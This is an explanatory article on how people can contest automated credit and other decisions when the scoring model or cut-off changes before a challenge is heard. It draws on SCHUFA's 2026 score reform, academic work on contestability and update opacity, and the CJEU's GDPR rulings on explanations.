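# Contesting decisions made by models that keep retraining on the people they judge

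## How a decision rule can change between a decision and a challenge

Lenders, employers, benefit agencies and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a payment or a delivery shift. Someone who loses out may want to contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong and asking the organisation to reverse it. European data protection law gives people that right for certain automated decisions. But a contest takes time, and in the meantime the organisation may have replaced its model or moved the threshold that turns the model's output into a yes or a no. The person is then contesting a decision made under a rule the organisation no longer uses, and it is not obvious which rule a reviewer should apply.

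### Scores, cut-offs and versions

A scoring model uses recorded facts about a person, called features, such as the number of loans she has or the age of her oldest credit card. It computes a score from them, a single number that in lending usually expresses how likely she is to repay. The lender decides by comparing the score with a cut-off, the lowest score it will accept. The model and the cut-off together form the decision rule.

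Often one organisation computes the score and another sets the cutoff. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, computes scores, and the banks, phone companies and shops that buy them set their own cutoffs. A bank can therefore change its decision rule without any change to SCHUFA's model.

Training sets the model's weights, which determine how much each feature counts. Developers take records of past customers and how their debts turned out, then adjust the weights until the scores fit those outcomes as well as they can. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a SCHUFA procedure of 2001 used about 6.7 million anonymised records and a "maturity period" of 15 months, presumably the time that bad debts need to show up. A lag like that limits how fast developers can sensibly retrain a credit model, since last month's borrowers have hardly had time to default.

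A version is one fixed state of the decision rule, in force from one update to the next. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data, produces a new version. So does moving the cut-off, even if the model stays the same. In online learning, the system updates the model after every case or small batch, so a version may last only minutes, and two people who apply on the same afternoon may face different rules.

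A person's score can also change when the rule has not, and from the outside this looks much like a change of rule. SCHUFA's *Why has my base score changed* explains that a score may rise because a contract has got older, although nobody has reported anything new. Under the bureau's current score, a person who has settled a recorded payment failure gets 100 points on that criterion, then 135 after a year and 152 after two, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing for clients of PwC's German law practice. Her points rise because the entry ages, while the version of the score stays the same. SCHUFA also refreshes people's data and scores every quarter, which a customer could easily take for a quarterly change of rule. The difference matters when someone contests a decision, because she can check her own file for an error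 or a new entry, but nothing in it would explain a change of version.

### Updating regimes and update opacity

Organisations update models because the world changes and the training data no longer matches it, which statisticians call dataset shift. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, traces it to changes in technology, population and behaviour, using mostly hospital examples. In credit scoring, SCHUFA justified its latest model partly by the spread of very small loans and comparison websites since 2016.

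Hatherley distinguishes three updating regimes, taken from earlier work by Jenkins and colleagues. Under conventional updating, developers change the model infrequently, when users complain or an occasional audit finds a fault, and they gather new training data each time. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, with automatic checks for drift, anomalies and bias, but developers still carry out each update as a separate step. Under continuous updating, monitoring results and a steady supply of new data feed directly into the model, with the aim of continually improving the system as well as keeping it from getting worse. Online learning is the fastest form of continuous updating.

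The step from dynamic to continuous updating matters most to someone contesting a decision. If updates happen separately on known dates, "the version in force on 3 May" identifies a single version. For a model that never stops updating, the phrase may also need a time of day, and someone must have decided in advance which of the model's states to save.

Hatherley introduces the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a system cannot explain, in general, why its current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. In the paper's example, a doctor enters three findings and receives a diagnosis. The system is then updated. When the doctor enters the same three findings for a second patient, who matches the first in every relevant respect, the system gives a different diagnosis.

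This problem is narrower than the common complaint that complicated models are opaque, because someone could have an excellent explanation of the current version and still not know what changed. The usual explanation tools vary the inputs to a single version and track how its output changes, so they don't help compare versions. Hatherley considers explanations designed to account for the difference between two real cases. Few researchers have worked on such explanations, and like existing tools, they would probably only approximate how the model works and might give a plausible reason instead of the real one. Another idea is an "update card" listing what developers changed, but this becomes impractical if the system changes every other day. A card also describes the model in general, which may not help a person whose own result flipped.

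People generally accept that human experts change their minds and that medical guidelines get revised. Hatherley argues that model updates are different because you can ask a human expert why the advice changed, and because an expert sees far fewer people than a widely deployed system does. This seems right for the large neural networks Hatherley has in mind, but it applies only partly to lending. If a credit score is a sum of points and the bureau publishes the points for both versions, a borrower can subtract her old score from her new one to see what the update did. Update opacity comes from complexity or secrecy, and an organisation could in principle remove both.

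It would still have a problem on its hands, as a very simple lender shows.

### A lender with a moving cut-off

A hypothetical lender keeps the same model but resets its cut-off every month, accepting anyone who scores at or above it. Successive versions of its decision rule use cut-offs of 500, 550, 575, 587.5 and 593.75. The cut-offs move because each one affects the data the lender uses to set the next.

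In the third month, a lender refuses an applicant because she scores 560 and the cut-off is 575. She finds out that the score included a debt that was not hers. Without the debt, she scores 580. She challenges the refusal, but by the time a reviewer hears the challenge in the fifth month, the cut-off is 593.75.

| Month | Cut-off | With the wrong debt (560) | Corrected (580) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | accept | accept |
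| 2 | 550 | accept | accept |
| 3, the decision | 575 | refuse | accept |
| 4 | 587.5 | refuse | refuse |
| 5, the hearing | 593.75 | refuse | refuse |

The reviewer can reach two different answers, even though the model has not changed, everyone can see the cut-offs, and the lender admits the mistake about the debt. The applicant should have received the loan under the month-three rule, with five points to spare, but she falls 13.75 points short under the month-five rule, and the lender would reject anyone else with her score.

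There are reasons for applying either cut-off. The lender made its mistake in month three, and without it she would have received the loan. But she is asking for a loan now, and the lender may have had good reasons for becoming stricter. The newer cut-off is not necessarily more accurate, however. Hatherley points out that the latest version of a model is not straightforwardly guaranteed to be right, and that extra training data can sometimes lower a model's accuracy.

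The calendar does odd things here as well. If the reviewer had heard the case before the end of month three, both approaches would have given her the loan. If the reviewer always applies the current rule, she loses because the hearing came late, which may have been the lender's doing. If the reviewer always applies the old rule, the lender has to make a loan in month five that it would refuse to an identical stranger who walks in the same day. (Had she applied in month two, she would have got the loan even with the wrong debt on her file. It is hard to see how that helps her, but it does show how much hung on the date.)

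The arithmetic cannot choose between 575 and 593.75. That depends on what a contest is supposed to put right.

### How often real rules change

A monthly reset is very fast by the standards of credit bureaus. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people and answers around 340,000 enquiries from companies a day (Hartmann, 2026, *Schufa*). The third generation of its scores dates from 2016, and it launched the successor ten years later, on 17 March 2026. For most of that decade, someone who disputed a SCHUFA score after six months, or after two years, would have found the same generation of the model still in use. SCHUFA covers nearly every adult in a large country, and its example shows that high-stakes scoring does not always involve nightly retraining.

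Part of the reason is regulation. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* explains that a bank generally has to notify its supervisor and get approval before moving to the new score. A shop or a delivery platform doesn't have to wait for such approval.

The new SCHUFA score is calculated very differently from the old ones. It uses twelve criteria, while the old scores used around 100 according to mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), or about 250 according to Huertas. Each criterion now earns points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999, whereas the old scores were percentages. Enquiries, the checks that companies run when someone applies for credit, now count for about 20 per cent, against 40 per cent in the old score for banks, and SCHUFA counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. Old scores cannot be converted into new ones, so a former 98.5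 per cent does not become 985 points.

According to SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas reports, 83 per cent of consumers stayed in the same score class when the score changed, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down. If those shares hold for everyone on file, the 8 per cent come to more than five million people. But a score class is a broad band rather than a decision. Most of those who dropped went from "excellent" to "good" and may never lose a contract because of it, while someone who stayed in her class could still have fallen below a particular lender's cut-off.

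For *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026. People reported that their scores fell when SCHUFA switched to its new scoring system, although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One person with more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts had a score of 695. Another person's score rose under the old system and fell sharply under the new one a day later. vzbv selected striking cases and warns that they allow no conclusion about how common the problem is.

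Consumers used to see the "base score", a general orientation value that SCHUFA calculated from its industry-specific scores and never passed on to companies. Some of those who saw a fall were therefore probably comparing the new score with a number that no bank had ever used, which is another reason for caution with these stories.

The base score is gone, but the six old industry scores that companies did use are still running, and companies may use them until the end of 2028. They cover banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. By March 2026 about a quarter of the companies that bought the industry scores had switched to the new score, and SCHUFA expected about half to have done so by the end of the year. SCHUFA also keeps other models beside the new one, including a separate score for mortgages, according to a mobiFlip report on research by the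 broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

So for almost three years, which version of the score is in force in Germany depends on the company using it. Two banks may judge the same person on the same day with different versions, and a refused applicant who checks SCHUFA's free consumer account will see the new score, whichever one the bank used.

Even a model that changes once in ten years can change in the middle of a case, and disputes about SCHUFA's old scores have continued since the changeover. On 21 October 2026, seven months after the launch, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the cases of four people who wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had scored them. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that they were disputing answers SCHUFA had given in 2023, under the old method. The court sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's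 *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The four were asking for an explanation, whereas the toy applicant wants a refusal reversed, but like her they are arguing about a rule that has since been replaced.

The ten-year figure also covers only the bureau's part of the decision rule, the score. Lenders set their own cut-offs and seldom publish them, so a bank could have moved its threshold many times between 2016 and 2026 while the score stayed the same. For fraud detection, hiring software and platform work, public dates like SCHUFA's are hard to find for either the scores or the cut-offs. Fraud models have an obvious reason to change often, since fraudsters adapt to whatever catches them, but that doesn't show how often they actually change.

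## Challenging a decision and asking how to change the next one

The applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused in month three can contest the refusal as wrong, or accept it and ask what she would have to change about herself to be approved next time. Researchers call the second response recourse, and they have studied it far more than the first.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse by what the person believes about the decision. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse believes the lender judged correctly that, as things stand, she would not repay. Good advice then changes both her and the decision. She pays off some debts and becomes a safer borrower, and the lender accepts her. An applicant who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid the loan,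 so only the decision needs to change.

The same sentence can help a person challenge a decision or change the next one. "With one debt fewer, you would have got the loan" is advice to a person who owes the debt, but the applicant in the toy example doesn't owe it and can use the sentence to begin a complaint.

Contest and recourse also concern different versions of the decision rule. An applicant contests the version that refused her, which may be gone, while recourse advice is about whichever version will be in force when she applies again, and may no longer work by then. But *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists recourse as one of the things researchers have meant by contestability, so an organisation that promises "contestability" may only be offering advice.

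### When a decision counts as wrong

To call a decision wrong, you need a standard to judge it by. Freiesleben and colleagues take theirs from the decision maker. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. They call these aims "ethical principles", but they only mean maxims that the decision maker has committed itself to, whether or not the maxims are any good. They then define three decisions about the same person, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

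| Decision | Formula | For a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d∗ = y | Yes if she will in fact repay (y = 1) |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Yes if people with her true features repay often enough |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Yes if the model's estimate, from the features on file, clears the cut-off |

Here x stands for her true features and x̃ for the features on file. The true probability that someone with features x repays is p(x), p̂ is the model's estimate of it, and τ is the cut-off. (The toy lender's cut-off is in points rather than probabilities, which makes no difference as long as a higher score means a higher probability.)

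A decision can be wrong because of errors in the person's file or in the model. Even a perfect model with perfect data will misjudge some people, because their features don't fully determine what they will do. A lender that requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment and refuses people with an 80 per cent chance knows that most of them would have repaid. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk, and a lender chooses how much of it to accept when it sets the cut-off.

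A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d∗, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). Two weaker levels concern possible people whose features lie within a small distance of those of the person judged. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the rule would decide wrongly about at least one such person. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for at least one of them, even if every decision is right.

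If the file is accurate, an epistemically contestable decision is always somewhere contestable, and a somewhere contestable decision always comes from a somewhere inaccurate model. Neither implication holds in reverse. Normative contestability doesn't fit into this chain of implications. A loan applicant who shows every sign of future default may win the lottery and repay, and refusing her would then be normatively wrong but epistemically correct.

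### Why explanations fall short

People often hope that an explanation of a decision will let them contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues look at three common tools:

- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the person's features that would flip the decision.
- LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered copies of the person, so that each feature gets a positive or negative weight.
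- Anchors finds a few conditions that keep the decision the same for nearly all similar people.

A person can then compare the result with common sense. Using a public set of 1,000 German loan records, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted if she had asked for 38 more. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so something is wrong with this model. (It was right 68 per cent of the time, in data where 70 per cent of borrowers were good risks, so a lender that accepted everybody would have done slightly better.)

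But that doesn't mean the applicant should have got her loan. The model may have been wrong about the request for 1,382 and right about the one for 1,344.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals the true probability of repayment, and the cut-off is 0.5. A faulty model gives people a score of 2x if they are below the middle and 2 − 2x if they are above it, so it accepts roughly those between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.2 and accepts a similar person at 0.26. The lender should have refused both, so the error was accepting the second person, even though the first person's refusal looks unfair by comparison.

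LIME has a similar problem. Around 0.6 the model's score falls as the true probability rises, which is backwards, yet everyone close to 0.6 correctly gets a yes. Anchors would report that anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a yes, but that decision is a mistake for people below 0.5 and not for someone at 0.55.

In these examples, common sense is right about how repayment works. Where it is wrong, a clash between common sense and the explanation shows nothing. Explanations can still help a person contest a decision by telling her where to look. If the toy applicant learns that she was denied the loan because of one particular debt, she will check that debt first, but she wins her case by proving that the debt isn't hers.

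### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make a lender change its mind by its own standards. The toy applicant has the simplest kind, an incorrect feature value. They prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is epistemically correct and the person can show that her true features would have led it to a different decision. The lender can reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, people would need to see the data the lender used and try a limited number of other inputs, which the authors call "what-if" access.

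The formulas, however, don't specify a date for the cut-off, τ. The toy applicant's corrected score passes the month-three cut-off, so by that standard the refusal was epistemically wrong. The same score fails the month-five cut-off, which would make the refusal correct by accident, even though it rested on someone else's debt. Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision makers to the inductive risk they have accepted, which suggests using the month-three cut-off, since that was the risk the lender accepted when it refused her. But they didn't write their definitions for a rule that changes, and the lender could reply that it now accepts less risk.

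Normative correctness avoids the problem, because d∗ does not depend on a cut-off. If she would have repaid the loan, the refusal was wrong in month three and is still wrong in month five. But nobody can find out whether she would have repaid, because she never got the loan.

Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give the same person different results. Developers make choices that the data don't settle, and some of these, such as the random seed used in training, are arbitrary. Different choices would have produced another model that was just as good on test data and might have accepted a person the first one rejected.

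Freiesleben and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often such models go wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 40 accept her. If the correct decision is to accept her, the 60 are wrong, and if it is to refuse her, the 40 are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares.

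The bound describes the lender's way of producing models, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, 40 of the models are mistaken but the lender's isn't one of them. The bound also shrinks when the models mostly agree. If 99 would accept her and the lender happened to deploy the one that refuses, the bound drops to 1 per cent, although she now has about as good a case as multiplicity could give anyone. The share of models that would have accepted her would be more useful to her.

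Arguing from multiplicity might even hurt the toy applicant. Her corrected score clears the month-three cut-off by only five points, and equally good models may well disagree about someone so close to the line, so the lender could answer that an approval would have been luck. The argument also fits poorly with her complaint about the debt, which relies on the model being right, because multiplicity gives reasons to doubt the model.

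The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model didn't use and that would change the result. A student whose essay is flagged by a cheating detector can bring her drafts and the essay's version history. A loan applicant might bring years of rent receipts. The lender's model doesn't take rent receipts as an input, so somebody has to judge how much they matter, and in practice this becomes a negotiation.

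Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of overruling evidence with the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also offer a theorem that deciding on more features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the lender knows the true probabilities. The theorem holds for a cut-off of one half but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose the lender requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment and accepts 100 people who each have a 92 per cent chance. About 8 of those decisions turn out wrong. New evidence then splits the group into 50 people at 99 per cent and 50 at 85 per cent. The lender refuses the second fifty, 42 or 43 of whom would have repaid, so it makes about 43 wrong decisions instead of 8.

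The lender is still better off by its own standards, because a 90 per cent cut-off implies that it considers a default nine times as bad as losing a good customer. Weighting the errors that way repairs the theorem, but the repaired theorem concerns only the lender's priorities and doesn't show that the fifty are better off.

### Objections to the rule itself

All of this holds the lender only to its own standards. If it insists on a 99 per cent chance of repayment, someone at 98 per cent has no epistemic complaint. Nor does someone who loses points for living in a poor neighbourhood, if the neighbourhood does predict default. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they leave such objections aside because fairness researchers already discuss them at length.

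The narrow approach has a practical advantage because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender has a reason to give way if applicants can show that they would be good customers. This depends on both sides wanting the same thing. The authors acknowledge that in many real disputes they don't, and leave open who would then provide the evidence.

Other people want broader grounds for contesting decisions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed responses to Australia's AI ethics framework. Some respondents wanted people to be able to contest discrimination against groups, the choice of features and training data, and the part humans play in a decision. Others pointed out that individuals will struggle to challenge the design of a complicated, opaque system.

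Discrimination is hard to see from a single decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) describes iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could show this because it had results for many applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

Retraining makes patterns of discrimination harder to find. If a company uses a discriminatory version for six months and a fair one for the next six, figures for the whole year will show a smaller gap than applicants faced in the first six months. Anyone looking for the pattern therefore needs to know which version decided each case. Sometimes the model itself is enough evidence, for instance if it explicitly subtracts points for something the law forbids a lender to consider.

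An organisation can also break a good rule. The toy lender's server might have applied next month's cut-off a few days early, or nobody might have looked at her score even though the lender's policy requires a person to look at every score within 20 points of the cut-off. An explanation of the score may not reveal such a mistake. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2020) points out that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't specifically reveal whether it followed the relevant rules. To check that, a reviewer has to compare what the system did with what the rules required at the time.

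### What a right to contest can offer

Stewart makes a similar complaint about explanations in general. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check the calculation, compare herself with similar people or see what happens if one input changes. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11.

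These figures are weak evidence of how access would affect everyone else. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely to win access, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also coded every case alone, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that are probably more likely to win anyway.

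Stewart proposes a more useful remedy. After an adverse decision, people would have 30 days to request access to a test interface, where they could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision. Stewart compares this duty to the legal doctrine of spoliation, under which a court can hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. If the tests ran on a retrained version instead, the toy applicant could remove the incorrect debt in month five, be refused again, and conclude that the debt had made no difference.

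In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) classify legal rights to contest along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. The first runs from contestation rules, which fix details in advance, such as the deadlines for complaining and for answering, to contestation standards, which establish the right but leave the details to whoever applies it. The second runs from procedural rights, which cover only how to bring a challenge, to substantive rights, which also set the grounds for one.

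Under a purely procedural rule, the applicant in the toy example might have 30 days to complain and the lender 30 days to answer. She could get her hearing on time and still be refused under the month-five cut-off. A substantive rule could also require the lender to reverse any refusal that was based on somebody else's debt. If she has only a standard, nobody has settled in advance which version counts, and the lender will probably be the first to decide.

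Yurrita and colleagues asked people what they would want when contesting a decision. In July and August 2023 they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven had high knowledge of AI, seven medium and seven low. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of illegal letting, threatened a fine of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet about the AI system behind the accusation, modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

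All of them first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed features with weights, such as "Street code +3.87", but this didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. They wanted a reason they could respond to, and many also wanted to know the policy behind it. Their next step depended on their situation. Someone who had let her home with a licence could produce it. Some began to question the system only when they imagined that they had never let the home at all, because their innocence would be so hard to prove.

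Here the dispute is about something that has already happened, so a person can sometimes prove what happened directly and win without knowing anything about the model. A loan applicant can't do this, because her dispute is about whether she would repay in the future.

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party to help them. They thought people could challenge the system itself more effectively as a group, partly because members could compare similar cases and spot repeated errors. The group would face the same difficulty as the regulators in a discrimination case if different versions of the model had judged its members.

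The study was small, and all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They were reacting to an imagined accusation, and a few admitted that they wouldn't normally have read the information sheet. Neither the letter nor the sheet mentioned a change of model, so we can't learn from the interviews whether people would care which version of the model a reviewer used.

Some grounds for challenging a decision depend on the old version of the model much more than others do. In the table, "the model" includes its cut-off.

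| Ground | What the person has to show | What she needs from the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation is false | She never let the flat, or she wrote the essay herself | Nothing |
| Overruling evidence | Facts the model never considered would change the result | The inputs, to show what was missing |
| Incorrect feature values | The file was wrong, and the true data give a different result | The inputs and the model |
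| Rule wrongly applied | The organisation departed from its own rule | The inputs and the model, or a record of the skipped step |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good models would have accepted her | The inputs and the model, with the training data and method |
| Unlawful rule | The rule uses something the law forbids | The model |
| Discriminatory effect | The rule disadvantages a group without a good reason | Many decisions made by the same version |

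## The right to an explanation in European law

To contest a decision on most of the grounds in that table, a refused applicant needs to know what data the lender had and how its model used that data. In the European Union, she can demand some of this information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts automated decisions and gives people a right to contest some of them, and Article 15 lets them ask for information about such decisions. Neither article mentions model versions, so it isn't obvious what a company owes someone it judged with a system it has since changed.

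### Articles 15 and 22

Under Article 22(1), a person has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In practice the article works as a ban with three exceptions. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented.

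Article 22(3) contains the right to contest. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and "contest the decision". If the controller relies on a law, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. The preamble lists a right to challenge the decision among the safeguards needed "in any case", but a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no rights by itself. Article 22(3) sets no deadline or grounds for contesting a decision, so in Kaminski and Urban's terms it is a contestation standard.

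Article 15 gives people a right of access, so anyone can ask a controller whether it is processing data about her and, if so, get a copy. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to know whether the controller makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information unasked, around the time they obtain the data.

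A controller normally has one month to answer a request, and it can take two more in complicated cases. By then it may have changed its rule. Suppose the applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused in month three asks for an explanation, and the lender replies in month four with an accurate account of the rule it uses on that day. The letter gives a cut-off of 587.5. She knows that she would score 580 without the wrong debt, so she concludes that the debt made no difference and drops her complaint. But the cut-off was 575 when the lender refused her, so she would have passed without the debt.

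### When a credit score counts as a decision

The articles fit less well when a bureau computes the score and a bank uses it than when a lender does its own scoring, because each company can say the other is responsible. This happened to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

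OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, whether Article 22 could apply to the score itself.

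In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December, the CJEU (2023) held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly, to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

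The judgment makes the bureau answerable for its model, but the bank still sets the cut-off. SCHUFA might explain how an applicant came to score 560 without telling her that she needed 575. If the bank refuses everyone below its cut-off without human review, its refusal is presumably an automated decision too, and she could ask the bank to explain it. She would then be asking two companies, and either could have changed its part of the decision rule since the refusal.

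SCHUFA had also asked the CJEU not to answer the question, partly because it had already erased the disputed score. The Court rejected this objection on the narrow ground that national courts decide which questions they need answered. It refuses a question only if the question obviously has nothing to do with the case. The Court did not decide at that stage whether a bureau must explain a score it no longer holds.

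### The procedure "actually applied"

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, CK, because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. That ruling became final, but the bureau told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done its duty. CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what the bureau had to disclose.

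The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a particular result. She must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. Sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation doesn't meet this duty, since most people couldn't follow either. But a controller can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues found this kind of counterfactual explanation useful for deciding where to look for a mistake, but unreliable as proof of one.

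The Court derived this right from the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which in its view is mainly to let people exercise their rights under Article 22(3). Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it.

The information CK received from the bureau, including a score, showed her as a very good credit risk, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a payment of 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the bureau's information was untrue. The CJEU held that if the bureau had not given CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain it under her right of access, because data that a controller generates about a person are also that person's personal data. If that profile differed from the result the bureau had told her about, the bureau had to explain the difference by setting out how it had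 arrived at the "actual" result. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there was such a difference.

A controller therefore cannot satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by explaining a calculation that gives a different result from the one behind the refusal. The judgment doesn't show why CK's two results differed. A controller could produce such a mismatch by retraining its model after a refusal, then running the person's data through the new version when she asks for an explanation. The Court's reasoning doesn't depend on the cause of the mismatch, so it should also cover retraining, although nobody argued the case on that basis.

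### Checking an explanation against other people's scores

The Vienna court had asked an expert how CK could know whether the bureau's explanation was true. The expert thought the bureau should disclose at least four things: the data it had processed about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value, such as age bands. To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores covering the six months before hers and the six months after, "obtained using the same calculation rule".

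These would presumably be other people's scores, since the Vienna court then asked about the privacy of third parties. CK could apply the disclosed formula to the people on the list and see whether it reproduced their scores. She could also check whether people whose data matched hers had received the same result.

The proposal assumes that a calculation rule lasts for a year. If a bureau instead changed its rule every week and scored 100 people a week, the twelve months around CK's score would contain about 5,200 scores from 52 versions of the rule.

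If the bureau lists only the scores made by the version that scored CK, she gets 100 scores, all from one week, and quite possibly none from a person with data like hers. If it lists all 5,200, each score would need a label with its version. A stranger with identical data might have received a different score in a different week, and without the labels CK couldn't tell whether the bureau had misdescribed its rule or merely updated it. Even with labels, the scores from the other 51 versions would be evidence only about rules that nobody applied to her.

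"The same calculation rule" is better read as the version of the model that scored CK. The bureau could run that version on the stored data of all 5,200 people, which would give her a large sample and a fair comparison, but only if the bureau had kept the old version and the old inputs. It would also have to process thousands of other people's data again to resolve one dispute over a phone contract.

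The hypothetical lender would have an easier time because its model never changes, so its scores stay comparable all year. Only its refusals are not comparable, because the cut-off moves.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It noted that CK could check the accuracy of her own data under the general right of access. For other people's data, it pointed to the procedure it had set out for trade secrets.

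### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian provision supported this by generally denying access that would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a ruling also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

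This procedure could help someone contest an old decision. A bureau that doesn't want to publish a retired model, perhaps because the new one resembles it, could still show it to a judge. The judge could compare the explanation CK received with the model and the 5,200 scores without showing her either. But CK would then have to trust that the judge, or an expert the judge appoints, had looked at the right version of the model.

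### Proving that there was a decision

Courts in Austria and Germany have since turned to the prior question of whether the person asking for an explanation was subject to an automated decision.

On 14 April 2019 a mail-order company asked an Austrian credit bureau for a man's credit score. Such companies use these scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. On 7 April 2021 the man asked the bureau for access to his data, and in July he complained to the data protection authority that it had not answered. In January 2022 the authority upheld his complaint in part. It found that the bureau had violated his right of access and ordered it to provide the information required by Article 15(1)(h). The bureau appealed and lost before the Federal Administrative Court in November 2025, but won before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof,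 on 11 June 2026.

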